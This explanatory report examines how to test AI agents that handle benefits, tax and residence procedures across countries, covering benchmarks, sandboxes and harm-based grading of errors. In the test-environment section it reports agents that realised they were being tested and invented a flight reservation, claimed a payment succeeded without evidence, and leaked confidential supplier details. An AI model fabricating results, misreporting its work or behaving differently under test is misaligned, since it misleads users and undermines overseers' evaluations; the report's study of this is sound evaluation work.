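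Testers can check facts, such as whether the measurements are right and the required documents are there. For the parts that depend on judgement, they could grade quality on a scale, as DraftNEPABench does for sections of US environmental reviews. According to OpenAI, this benchmark scores agents' drafts from 1 to 5 across 102 tasks, taking account of structure, clarity, accuracy and references. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) reports that the agents' results were promising but still required human oversight. For a building permit, testers would need to score the measurements separately, because a clear and well-organised application could otherwise get a good mark even if it put a wall in the wrong place.

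## Do results from one country hold in another?

Most of the tests described so far use American rules. Whether their results hold in Austria or Britain depends on why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that guesses when it should ask will probably do so on any country's website. But learning SNAP's income limits from American web pages doesn't help an agent with Austrian unemployment benefit.

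### What changes at a border

People who lose their jobs take broadly similar steps in many countries. They find out what they can claim, prove who they are and what they earned, fill in a form and wait for a decision. The details can differ in at least six ways.

| What changes | Example after a job loss | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| The law | How long she must have worked to qualify | The same facts have a different correct answer |
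| The language | Official terms that she would never use herself | An agent may know the rule but misunderstand the applicant or the form |
| What the state already knows | Whether the agency has her wages from her employer | The agent either collects facts or checks them |
| Digital identity | Whether she needs a chip card or a phone app to log in | The agent may get no further than the login page |
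| Officials' discretion | Whether she had a good enough reason to resign | There may be no single correct answer |
| The route of appeal | Which body reviews a refusal, and by what date | An agent may miss a deadline that does not exist elsewhere |

Law and language don't always vary together. Germany and Austria share a language but have different unemployment insurance, while Switzerland applies one federal unemployment law in German, French and Italian. The law can also differ within a country, as SNAP's asset limits do between US states.

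Officials' discretion can distort a comparison between countries without anyone noticing. Testers usually drop cases on which their experts disagree, because these have no clear reference answer. Suppose they start with 100 cases in each of two countries and keep 95 in one but only 60 in the other, where officials have more discretion. An agent that scores 80% in both has done equally well only on the cases that remain, and in the second country these leave out 40% of the original sample.

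### Checking a tax return or building one

An agent needs different skills to do taxes in the United States and in Denmark. American taxpayers have to prepare a return from wage statements and other records, and TaxCalcBench and TaxLab test agents on parts of that job. In Denmark, employers and banks report wages and interest to the tax authority, which sends most people a completed calculation. The taxpayer has to check it and correct it, for instance by adding the cost of a long commute.

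The usual accuracy measures are misleading when the state has already filled in the return. If 100 pre-filled returns have 20 entries each, and 20 of the returns contain one wrong entry, an agent that approves everything without reading it gets 99% of entries and 80% of whole returns right. Its score on whole returns would be higher than that of the best agent in TaxLab, which had to prepare the returns itself.

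Testers in a country with pre-filled returns should therefore plant errors and report both the share of planted errors that the agent finds and the share of correct entries that it wrongly changes. The agent that approves everything scores zero on both. The second figure matters because most entries are already correct. In the same 100 returns, an agent that fixed 15 of the 20 errors but changed 2% of the 1,980 correct entries would introduce about 40 new errors.

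The agent also needs to question official data. Robodebt took annual incomes from tax records, but those figures couldn't show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. A taxpayer may be less inclined to question a figure from the government than one she typed in herself.

A pre-filled return is behind a login, so an agent cannot check it without some form of access to the taxpayer's account, whereas it can draft an American return from the taxpayer's own papers. A country that makes filing easier for its citizens can therefore be harder for an outside agent to work in. Testers should report separately how often the agent gained access to the account and how well it did once it had access.

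### Four benchmarks from outside the United States

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* covers British public services, and *TaxPraBen* covers Chinese tax. *MÖVE*, which Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built at Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and identity company, covers German public administration. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers policy texts in Chinese and English. None of these recent benchmarks tests an agent's actions.

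| Benchmark | Date | What it tests | Size | Best average score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* | February 2026 | Questions from citizens | 22,066 questions, 11 models | 0.873 |
| *TaxPraBen* | April 2026 | Tax questions, calculations and documents | About 7,300 items in 14 datasets, 19 models | 0.477 on applying tax knowledge |
| MÖVE, by Dalerci and colleagues | June 2026 | Documents, and questions about them | Ten datasets, 39 models | 0.780 for summaries, 0.704 for answers, 0.671 for finding topics |
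| POLIS-Bench, by Yang and colleagues | November 2025 | Questions about policy texts | 3,058 items, 558 of them for testing | 0.77 |

The scores in the last column are not comparable. GPT-4o scored 0.786 on the British questions, 0.692 on the German ones and 0.464 at applying Chinese tax knowledge, but these scores measure different things, so they don't show that the model knows Britain better than China.

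The British score is based on individual facts. A language model wrote the questions and expected answers from pages on the government's website, phrasing the questions the way people ask for advice on Reddit. Software splits the tested model's answer into separate claims and checks each one against the expected answer. The score is the F1 measure described earlier. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1.

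This formula can give full marks to an answer that leaves out a required fact. If the expected answer has four facts, including a deadline, a model can make four supported claims about two of them, omit the deadline, and still score 4/4 on both precision and recall. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the best average, made almost 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained, so many of its claims could have repeated the same facts.

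Averages also hid some very bad answers. OpenAI's o3 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81, so most of its answers were close to perfect and some were close to useless. Without example answers to imitate, no model declined more than 1.4% of the questions, so users would rarely have received a refusal instead of a bad answer.

The Chinese tax score is a poor guide to how a current agent would handle a Chinese employee's annual return. It mixes exact matches with measures of how similar two texts are, so a score of 0.477 for Baidu's ERNIE-3.5 does not mean that the model got 47.7% of items right. The items also have little in common with an American tax return. *TaxPraBen* draws on exam guides, official announcements, court judgments and questions that taxpayers posted on an official message board. Many of the items concern companies and value-added tax, and one asks which article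 of the criminal law a man broke by selling tax invoices outside a hotel. For calculations, the instructions limit the answer to 30 characters, which leaves a model little room to show its working. All the models tested date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Knowing the rules or reading them

A more useful distinction is between tests that require the model to know the rules and tests that give it the rules to read. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* and the question-and-answer parts of *TaxPraBen* rely on what the model learned in training. Results on these tests probably don't transfer well between countries, because the internet contains far more discussion of some countries' rules than others'. Even within one country, a model may know the national rule but not the local ones. In one Chinese example, the national government had halved its share of a levy on cultural businesses, but each province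 could choose its own reduction of up to 50% for the local share. A model that knew only the national rule could give a firm the wrong amount.

In most MÖVE tasks, the model is given a document and has to summarise it, answer questions about it or pick out its topics. Reading skills should transfer more easily between countries, but Dalerci and colleagues' results show that they can vary even within one language. Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first at summarising two of the four sets of German-language texts, but 27th on the Swiss court decisions. The style of the decisions probably matters more than Swiss law, because the model was given the text.

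Long texts may also be harder for the models. They averaged 0.676 and 0.646 on the two sets of questions with short passages, but only 0.594 on legal texts with a mean length of about 5,500 words. The reference answers for the legal texts came from websites and nobody had checked them by hand, so part of the gap may be due to bad reference answers.

Dalerci and colleagues also argue that translating a benchmark solves only part of the problem. A question about American civics is still about American civics when it is translated into German. An agent could score well on a SNAP test translated into German and still fail one on German benefits.

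In POLIS-Bench, eight of the 11 models did better on the English questions than on the Chinese ones, two did better in Chinese, and one did equally well in both. GPT-4.1 tied for first place in English with a score of 0.75 but came fifth in Chinese with 0.62, so the best model for one set of documents is not always the best for another. Yang and colleagues collected 500 texts in each language but do not describe them as matched pairs. The gap between the English and Chinese scores may therefore come from the language, the policies or the difficulty of the questions.

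One possible remedy is to train a model on local material. After training on 2,500 of the POLIS-Bench questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.96 on the 558 test questions, up from about 0.53. But Yang and colleagues split the questions at random, and each policy text supplied about three, so about 97% of the test questions would have shared a text with at least one training question. The model may have learned the texts or the style of the expected answers, so the score doesn't show how it would do on a new policy, let alone another country's.

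### Real British rules and invented ones

An agent that can read unfamiliar rules could work in a country it knows little about. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models real and invented rules, along with an applicant's details, and asked whether the applicant qualified. They compared the answers with those of a rules engine built by their own company, Aethis.

Of the 225 scenarios, 99 covered two requirements for British citizenship: knowledge of life in the UK and command of English. Doake, an immigration solicitor, wrote this part of the benchmark. Every frontier model tested scored 100% on both requirements. Cheaper models were less reliable, and GPT-5-nano got only 48.8% of the cases on the English requirement right. These results apply only to two isolated requirements, whereas a whole citizenship decision involves other rules with more complicated exceptions.

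The frontier models' errors came in the other 126 scenarios, which used an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance policy modelled on real clauses. Under the spacecraft law, an applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case (D). An applicant therefore meets this requirement if

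A or (B and not C) or D.

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence meets the requirement only through D. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this case wrong in all three attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in two of three. Both models often applied the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right that month. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each, it was wrong all 70 times, so a majority vote would not have helped. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right but missed two of the 58 insurance cases. In that first round, every error denied a person something they were entitled to, which in a benefits system would be an underclaim.

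When the researchers prompted Opus to consider each exemption separately, its wrongful refusals fell from seven to four. But it also accepted 20 applicants who did not qualify, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

In April, the researchers repeated the test with the same prompt. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and GPT-5.4 got every insurance case right, although neither model's name had changed. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse on the spacecraft cases, falling from 62 to 60. Current models may well get all of these cases right. Results from a test in Germany in March and one in Austria in April might therefore differ only because the developer had updated the model in between.

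The Aethis engine scored 100% throughout, but Simpson and colleagues scored it against the same formal rules that it runs. The result shows that the engine applies its rules consistently, not that the rules interpret the law correctly. A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks written by other people. A language model extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules. This combination got 94.8% right, compared with 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 working alone. The advantage was small, and the tasks covered areas such as contracts and the rules of evidence, not benefits.

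Results on the invented spacecraft law may not predict how models would handle the law of a small country they have rarely seen. The spacecraft law was both less familiar and more complicated than the British requirements, so the test cannot show which difference caused the errors. Testers could find out by rewriting the British requirements under invented names while keeping their structure. If scores stayed at 100%, unfamiliarity alone would not be the problem, and an agent with access to a small country's rules might do well there. The test also gave the models every relevant rule and fact, so it did not measure whether they could find these themselves.

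### One job loss in three countries

A comparable test could follow one life event, such as losing a job, in the United Kingdom, Germany and Austria. Germany and Austria share a language, which allows a clean comparison. Losing a job usually involves a claim, proof of past work and continuing duties, and sometimes an appeal.

The testers would give experts in each country the same life story and ask them to work out its legal consequences. For example, a 35-year-old who has never claimed unemployment benefit might have worked for ten months, had no job for sixteen, then worked for three months until her employer dismissed her. In 2025, Germany normally required 12 months of insured work in the previous 30, so she would qualify with 13. Austria normally required 52 weeks in the previous 24 months for a first claim. Only about eight months of her work fell within that period, so she would not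 qualify unless an exception applied.

The agent would also need to ask different questions in each country. In Austria, some activities during the sixteen-month gap, such as certain kinds of training, could extend the period that counted. In Germany, she had to register as looking for work three months before her job ended or, if she had less notice, within three days of learning that it would end, so the agent would need to ask when she found out. In Britain, one benefit depended on her National Insurance contributions in earlier tax years, while Universal Credit depended on her savings and any partner's income. A translated script with one fixed list of questions would miss most of these differences.

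For each country, two local experts, such as a benefits adviser and a former caseworker, should write the reference answers separately and then compare them. The answers should cover what the applicant can claim, the deadlines, the documents, the form entries and the facts that the agent has to ask for. If the experts disagree because an official would have discretion, the testers should keep the case, accept a range of answers and require the agent to explain that the outcome is uncertain.

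To separate the effects of language from those of law, the test would have the simulated applicant describe every case once in German and once in English, while the official forms stayed in the country's own language. This is realistic, since an English speaker in Vienna has to deal with German forms. The translators would have to preserve the applicant's level of knowledge. If she says "my boss let me go" in English, the German version must not use the legal term for dismissal, because identifying the legal category is part of the agent's task.

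Advisers who had not helped write the cases would handle the same applicants in their country's own language, with the same access to official guidance. The table shows invented results for the share of cases that are entirely correct.

| Country | Agent, applicant writes German | Agent, applicant writes English | Local adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 66% | 85% |
| Austria | 52% | 49% | 65% |
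| United Kingdom | 71% | 78% | 90% |

In these results, the agent scores three to seven points lower when the language changes but the law stays the same. It scores 18 points lower when the law changes from German to Austrian and the applicant still writes in German. The Austrian cases may have been harder, because the Austrian adviser also scored lower than the German one. The agent is 15 points behind the adviser in Germany and 13 behind in Austria, so its lower score doesn't show that it is much worse at Austrian law.

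The agent's score is measured against an adviser's, so a tired or inexperienced adviser would make the agent look better. Each country therefore needs several advisers. With 100 cases per country, chance alone could move the difference between the agent's German and Austrian scores by about 13 points either way. The comparison between languages is more precise because it uses the same cases in both languages, but a gap of three or four points could still be due to chance.

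All three countries should run the test in the same week with the same model settings, since a model can change without its name changing. They should also repeat each case several times. Singapore and Korea have already run a joint test of agents, so this kind of cooperation is feasible.

Testers could give the agent a working login for the main test and measure separately how often it gets through the real identity check with the applicant's help. Otherwise, an agent blocked by a strict login would appear not to understand that country's benefits. Testers should also give the agent whatever information the state would already hold. If the German agency has an employer's statement of wages but the British form asks the applicant for them, the test should preserve that difference and score checking wages separately from collecting them.

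### Which comparisons would be fair

Such a test would support some comparisons between countries much better than others.

| Comparison | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same cases in two languages within one country | Yes | The law and the correct answer stay the same |
| The agent's distance from local advisers | Mostly | It allows for harder cases, if the advisers are equally skilled |
| How often the agent invents a fact or fails to ask | Mostly | These errors mean the same everywhere, but some procedures offer more chances to make them |
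| The order in which several agents rank | Mostly | All the agents face the same cases in each country |
| Raw accuracy in two countries | No | The cases, forms and amount of pre-filled data differ |
| Money lost through errors | Not directly | Benefits differ in size, and another benefit may make up part of a loss |
| Success on appeal | No | The deadlines, reviewing bodies and standards differ |

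Even a fair comparison of these three countries would not show how the agent would do in a fourth, though the types of error would give some indication. If the agent failed in all three countries to ask about the gap in employment, it would probably fail to ask in Korea too, and its developer could work on that fault without waiting for a Korean test. But if most of its mistakes were about Austrian qualifying periods, correcting them would not help a Korean claimant, and only a test written by Korean experts would show whether the agent knew the Korean rules.

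## How can agents be tested without touching real cases?

To test an agent on a whole procedure, testers have to let it submit an application. On a real benefits website, an invented application would be a false declaration to a public body. Propel's testers avoided this by telling the agents not to submit, so their test could not show how either agent would handle the agency's reply.

Invented applications also take up staff time. A benchmark with 100 cases, three agents and ten attempts per case would produce 3,000 applications. If a caseworker spent half an hour on each, real claimants would lose 1,500 hours of the agency's time. Testers could instead recruit people with real claims, but that would give an unproven agent their bank statements and Social Security numbers, and a mistake could cost them a payment.

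Results from a live website are also hard to compare. An account that has already filed a claim is different on the next attempt, and testers can't reset it. The pages may also change between runs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed failures on five benchmarks in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, including AssistantBench, which sends agents onto the open web. In five of the 23 AssistantBench failures, the task itself was broken. For example, some agents ran into dead search engines or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out.

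Some agencies forbid this kind of access. HMRC (2026), the British tax authority, bars software that signs in to its online services and imitates a person using them, even if the software only reads the pages. The ban covers browser automation, so it appears to rule out a consumer agent working in a taxpayer's account, whether for a test or a real return. Software may still use HMRC's APIs, which let programs exchange data directly. The taxpayer signs in with HMRC and authorises the software, which never sees the password. In May 2026, HMRC said it would clarify its policy on automation later in the year.

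### The parts of a test environment

A test environment is a copy or simulation of an official system in which nothing reaches a real case file. A complete test environment for benefits would need at least seven parts, and several existing environments have some of them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes two environments that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea built for office, customer service and personal tasks. HMRC's *Testing in the sandbox* describes one for makers of tax software.

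| Part | What it would do in the mother's SNAP case | Something similar that exists |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the portal | Show the agent the real site's menus, warnings and time limits | The simulated visa portal in OSWorld 2.0 |
| Invented but consistent records | Supply payslips, bank statements and rent receipts that agree | The files and databases that Baek and colleagues describe |
| A simulated applicant | Mention the brother or the childcare only if the agent asks | TaxLab's simulated taxpayer |
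| A clock | Make months of deadlines pass in an hour | Adjustable dates on the records in the Singapore and Korea test |
| An agency that replies | Ask for proof, hold an interview and decide the claim | Success and error messages from HMRC |
| A reset | Give every agent the same starting point | A fresh test user from HMRC |
| A block on outgoing traffic | Stop a test claim or email from reaching a real office | Local copies of most tools in the Singapore and Korea test |

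Testers need to take care to keep the records consistent. If the mother earns $17 an hour and works 22 hours a week, each fortnightly payslip should show $748 before tax, and the deposit in her bank account should match the payslip's net pay. If the testers get one of these figures wrong by accident, a careful agent will stop to ask about it and may lose marks for it. The records should also include irrelevant material, as real household papers do. In the Singapore and Korea test, the agents had to find what they needed in unsorted files and histories.

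The simulated clock and the simulated agency's actions have to be coordinated. Suppose the agent submits the mother's form on day 1. The software moves the date to day 5 and puts a letter in her online account that requires proof of her childcare costs by day 15. It then moves the date forward in steps and lets the agent act at each one. If the agent never opens the account, the deadline passes and the simulated agency decides the claim without the deduction. A rules engine can calculate this decision from what the agent filed. In some cases, the testers can make the agency pay too little, to see whether the agent notices and appeals in time.

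Adjustable dates are much simpler than such a clock. Baek and colleagues used them to make a meeting or an order fit the story, but their tasks did not require an agent to come back weeks later.

### Data leaks in routine tasks

The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested whether agents leak private information during ordinary work, when nobody is trying to trick them. The 12 tasks included welcoming new employees, answering a customer about a late delivery and booking a flight. Each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on each task, for 720 attempts in all. A fourth model played the user and graded the attempts against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety, such as whether any email contained a secret access key.

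In the delivery task, a pushy customer asked for the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the models did the task correctly in every attempt but also broke at least one safety criterion each time. The third model gave away nothing and did the task almost as well.

The agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But only 15% to 58% of attempts were both fully correct and fully safe, because an attempt that fails a single criterion doesn't count. Whole-case accuracy is lower than field accuracy for the same reason.

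Most of these agents worked for companies, but a claimant's agent could make a similar mistake. If the agency asks the mother for proof of rent, the agent might upload a whole bank statement, which also shows her medical bills and the money her brother sends her. The agent would still pass a test that checked only whether the agency received proof of rent.

The test environment affected the scores. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of attempts in Singapore's environment but only 35.0% in Korea's. Both institutes used the same models, tasks and grading criteria, but they built their tools separately and connected the simulated user in different ways. A comparison of agents in Germany and Austria could be misleading for the same reason if each country built its own environment. Running a few identical cases in both environments would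 be one way to check for this effect.

Simulated users also caused problems. In one attempt at the flight booking, the agent said it could not find the confirmation, and the simulated user invented a reservation number, flight times and a price. In another, the user offered to do the booking itself. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the user began to act as the assistant. Baek and colleagues made the user invent less by giving it more facts about the situation and telling it to keep to them. In a benefits test, if a simulated applicant made up a childcare bill, the agent would make an error by recording what it was told.

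Agents can also behave differently when they realise they are in a test, though this was rare and happened only in the flight task. In one case, the booking site did not open, so the agent decided that it was in a "demo/test environment", made up a reservation and prepared to add the flights to a calendar. An unconvincing copy of a benefits portal could have the same effect, and testers would not know whether the agent would have invented an answer on the real site.

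The block on outgoing traffic was incomplete. The institutes connected some agents to a real workspace on Slack, a messaging service, because the service was hard to copy. In another flight booking, an agent said that the payment had gone through, although nothing on the page showed this, and then created two events in a real Google calendar. This may be tolerable for a message or a calendar entry, but a benefits test should not be able to reach a live government server.

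An agent can look safe because it failed early. If it never sends an email, for example, it cannot leak anything in one. The institutes therefore marked safety criteria as not applicable when the agent didn't get far enough to be tested on them, and reported how often this happened. For one model on Korea's tasks, 19.1% of the safety criteria were not applicable. Similarly, an agent that gets stuck on the second page of a SNAP form should get no credit for leaving the declaration unticked.

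### Old claims in a Colorado sandbox

Invented records are safe to use but may be tidier than real ones. In Colorado, researchers used real unemployment claims that the state had already decided, so the test could not change any payment. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, a collaboration between Stanford University, the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. The tool they tested was for adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, rather than for claimants.

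The sandbox was part of the state's secure cloud system. It held data on more than 3.3 million questions about why people had left their jobs, from claims filed since January 2022. The records included statements from claimants and employers, demographic details, and the officials' reasons and decisions. To protect privacy, the claimants' records never left the system, so the researchers had to use models they could download and run inside it, which ruled out the leading commercial models.

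Agency staff helped choose what the tool would do. The researchers watched adjudicators at work and saw how long they spent writing follow-up questions to claimants and employers. Many adjudicators kept their own questions in spreadsheets and pasted them into each case. The researchers trained two small models on past questions from the adjudicators whom managers identified as the most experienced. One model read a claim and suggested topics, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift", and the other drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator picked.

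Eight adjudicators then took part in a randomised trial with 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. They used the tool in alternate weeks. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800 because one adjudicator left partway through. Six senior managers and quality reviewers compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the agency had originally sent, or questions the model had written alone.

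All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts written with it. The average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3. Adjudicators usually edited the model's draft, using it unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarding it. Reviewers preferred the edited versions to the model's own.

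The tool looked much better when compared with the original questions from past cases. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions in 54% of 90 comparisons and the original ones in 31%. Magesh and colleagues say that the model "significantly outperformed" the original questions, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Reviewers also preferred questions written by adjudicators working without the tool to the original ones, by 56% to 26% in 105 comparisons. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been better than average, worked without the pressure of a backlog, or taken more care because they were in a study. Comparing the tool only with past work would have credited it with the effects of these differences.

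The tool showed one sign of a benefit. Two adjudicators said that it often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Without the tool, their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'. The researchers conclude that the tool may make officials' work more consistent, but this result comes from only two people, grouped by what they said after using it, so it justifies only further study.

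Nobody sent the trial's draft questions to a claimant, so the trial could not show whether better questions led to faster or more accurate decisions. Researchers would have the same difficulty testing a citizen's agent on old claims. When the agent asks something the original official never asked, the file has no answer, and a simulated applicant would have to invent one.

The control group is the part of this trial most worth copying. Testers should compare an agent's applications with those of people who fill in the same forms in the same environment without the agent. Comparing the agent's error rate with an agency's historical rate could make a useless agent look good, because applicants in a study have more time and fewer worries than someone who has just lost a job.

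### Test systems from the tax authorities

Tax authorities already run test systems for companies that make tax software. An agent's developer could use these to test whether the agent can send a return and deal with a rejection, which TaxLab and TaxCalcBench don't test.

The American tax filing test system is the most useful for testing agents without touching real cases. According to the IRS's *Assurance Testing System (ATS) Guidelines for Modernized e-File (MeF) Individual Tax Returns* (2025), a software developer must register, prepare returns for a set of invented taxpayers and send them to the test system. The system checks each file's structure, then applies business rules, such as requiring a signature. It reports any errors, and the developer can correct them and resubmit as often as necessary. To keep real taxpayers' data out of the tests, the system rejects any Social Security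 number whose fourth and fifth digits are not both zero.

Once the software has passed, developers may send their own test cases all year round. A developer could therefore have an agent interview a simulated taxpayer, prepare the return and send it through approved software. If the test system rejected the return, the developer could see whether the agent found the real cause or just changed entries until the error went away. The developer should write new cases, because the IRS publishes its own scenarios online and a model may have seen them in training.

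The British sandbox is less demanding. Developers create test users and connect their software to copies of HMRC's APIs, with no identity checks. Some copies store what the software sends. Others return what HMRC calls "hard-coded happy path responses", so an agent could get the same success message whatever income it reported. Developers can trigger certain errors, but HMRC's *Individual Calculations (MTD) API* warns that the sandbox may not cover every scenario. To reset a test, developers can create a new user or delete their stored data with a tool described in HMRC's *Self-Assessment Test Support (MTD) API*. An older HMRC service, for Self Assessment returns, applies business rules as well as format checks, according to a 2020 HMRC guide.

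In Australia, developers build against a test environment separate from the live system. According to *Getting started*, from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), they must also answer a security questionnaire and pass the ATO's tests before it approves their product. *Software development steps*, from SBR, the government's programme for reporting by software, describes a set of test cases that each product has to run. The ATO (2025) allows only these conformance tests unless a developer negotiates more, and testing an agent on hundreds of invented taxpayers with complicated circumstances would probably need such an agreement. The ATO also tells developers not to test files on its live portals.

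All three systems receive data from software and have no web pages for an agent to read, so they can't be used to test whether an agent would misunderstand "paperless" or tick a declaration. This may matter less for tax in Britain, because HMRC's ban leaves the APIs as the permitted route for software.

A tax return can be wrong even if a test system accepts it. Suppose a taxpayer's wage statements add up to $28,000, but the agent enters $23,000 and carries that figure through the rest of the return. Every field will have the right format and every sum will be correct. Only a reference answer based on the wage statements would reveal the missing $5,000.

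HMRC leaves this kind of testing to developers. In its January 2026 *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, it expects strong testing of AI tax products but does not approve any of them. It also expects the software to remind users that they are responsible for the accuracy of their returns. HMRC separately plans to tighten standards for tax software, including on correct outcomes and error handling, so official tests may eventually check more than format.

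### Scoring the result or the path

When an agent finishes a task, testers can check the final state of the system, such as the entries in the mother's submitted form, or the path, meaning everything the agent did to get there. Checking the final state takes little effort and allows for different ways of doing the task, but it can miss skipped steps, as the CXBench results showed.

Checking the agent's path can catch these, but it may be too strict. An agent could upload the payslips before or after filling in the income page, and either order is fine. Testers should require a step only when the rules or the applicant's consent depend on it, as with SOPBench's age check.

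Checks of the final state can also be too strict. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues sampled 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The benchmarks covered websites, office software and desktop tasks. Two language models reviewed all the attempts, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed.

They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected its answer or its method. In the other seven, the task was broken. One required the agent to report the computer's battery level, but the simulated computer had no battery data.

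| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Task done but marked as failed | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

These errors can change a score noticeably. If the scoring program marks 60 of an agent's 100 tasks as failed and 10.7% of those verdicts are wrong, the agent's score should be about 46% instead of 40%. The true error rate is uncertain. Based on 150 attempts, the overall rate of wrong verdicts could plausibly lie between 10% and 22%. The reviewers also often disagreed, and their individual estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 attempts they all reviewed.

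WorkArena's result is encouraging for tests of official forms, because its scoring programs check records and fields in a business database, much as a SNAP test would check a submitted application. But the review covered only 24 failures, so it could have missed an error rate of around 10%. Official forms can also cause their own scoring errors. For example, a program that expects "0" for childcare costs might reject a blank box that the agency would treat as zero.

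Testers can find such faults by trying the scoring program on several correct applications and several wrong ones before any agent takes the test. They should also keep screenshots of each attempt. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of the models found 8 wrongly rejected attempts instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

A full record also shows why an agent failed. Of the 122 genuine failures, 36 came mainly from repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page stayed the same. Clicking in the wrong place and similar slips were less common than planning badly or failing to check the result, so more accurate clicking alone would not have prevented most of these failures.

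The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how often the benchmarks passed an agent that should have failed. For benefits, that mistake is more dangerous than an unfair failure, because developers have a reason to investigate a failure but nobody has the same reason to recheck a pass. An agent that leaves out childcare costs could score well and then be used for thousands of real households.

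## How should errors be graded by the harm they do?

A pass rate can favor the more harmful agent because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose one agent makes mistakes in 10% of cases, each costing the user $20, and another makes mistakes in 5% of cases, each costing $3,000. The second agent has the higher pass rate, but it loses its users an average of $150 per case (0.05 × $3,000), compared with $2 for the first (0.10 × $20).

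Some mistakes do no damage because someone catches them in time, so the calculation needs a third term:

expected loss per case = chance of an error × cost of the error × chance that nobody catches it in time

If people caught 90% of the second agent's mistakes before they did damage, its expected loss would fall to $15 per case. To reduce it to $2, they would have to catch almost 99%. The chance of catching a mistake also depends on its kind, since a caseworker is more likely to notice a wrong wage than missing childcare costs. Testers therefore need to estimate this chance separately for each kind of error and add up the expected losses.

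An average also hides how the losses are spread. An agent that costs 100 households $30 each has the same expected loss as one that costs a single household $3,000, but only the household that loses $3,000 is likely to fall behind on its rent. A severity grade can show this difference.

### What makes one error worse than another

Six features of an error largely determine how much harm it does.

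| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount relative to income | What share of a month's household income is lost? | $50 is 3% of the mother's monthly wages of about $1,620, but less than 1% of $6,000 |
| Reversibility | Can the household get back to where it would have been? | Back payments can replace a late benefit but cannot undo an eviction |
| Time to discovery | How long will the error continue? | A loss of $50 a month grows to $600 in a year |
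| Legal exposure | Could the error lead to a penalty or a loss of status? | An untrue statement about who lives in the home can lead to a fraud inquiry |
| Who bears the loss | Does it fall on the household, the public or someone else? | The public bears an overpayment until the agency recovers it from the household |
| Direction | Is it an underclaim or an overclaim? | An overclaim may come back as a debt, while an underclaim may never come to light |

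The four-level scale below is an illustration, not an official standard, and others could reasonably choose different thresholds. "Loss" means the total the household has lost by the time someone is likely to find the error.

| Level | Loss as a share of one month's household income | Repair | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Up to 1% | A quick correction, or none | None |
| 2. Moderate | 1% to 10% | A letter or phone call before a deadline | A query from the agency |
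| 3. Serious | 10% to 100% | An appeal, a new claim or months of repayments | A debt or a civil penalty |
| 4. Severe | More than 100% | Not fully possible, even if the money comes back | An allegation of fraud, or loss of legal status |

An error takes the highest level it reaches in any column. If testers averaged the columns, a small financial loss could lower the grade of an error that also led to the loss of a residence permit. Next to the grade, testers should record the direction of the error and who bears the loss. Neither makes an error more or less serious by itself, but both affect who is likely to notice it and who needs compensation.

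The next table grades five errors. The two tax errors come from TaxCalcBench, and the other three are invented.

| Error | Likely result | Direction | Who bears the loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calculates tax from percentage rates instead of the official table | The tax is $3 too low | Overclaim | The public | 1 |
| It puts a savings penalty on the wrong line, so the return shows $10 of interest instead of $1,222 | The tax is right, but the tax authority asks for an explanation | Neither | The taxpayer, in time | 2 |
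| It leaves out the mother's childcare costs | She loses $50 a month until her renewal a year later | Underclaim | The household | 3 |
| It fails to report that her hours have gone back up to forty a week | She is overpaid by $150 a month for eight months and has to repay $1,200 | Overclaim | The public, then the household | 3 |
| It does not notice that an upload failed during a residence permit renewal | A worker loses the right to work | Neither | The worker and family | 4 |

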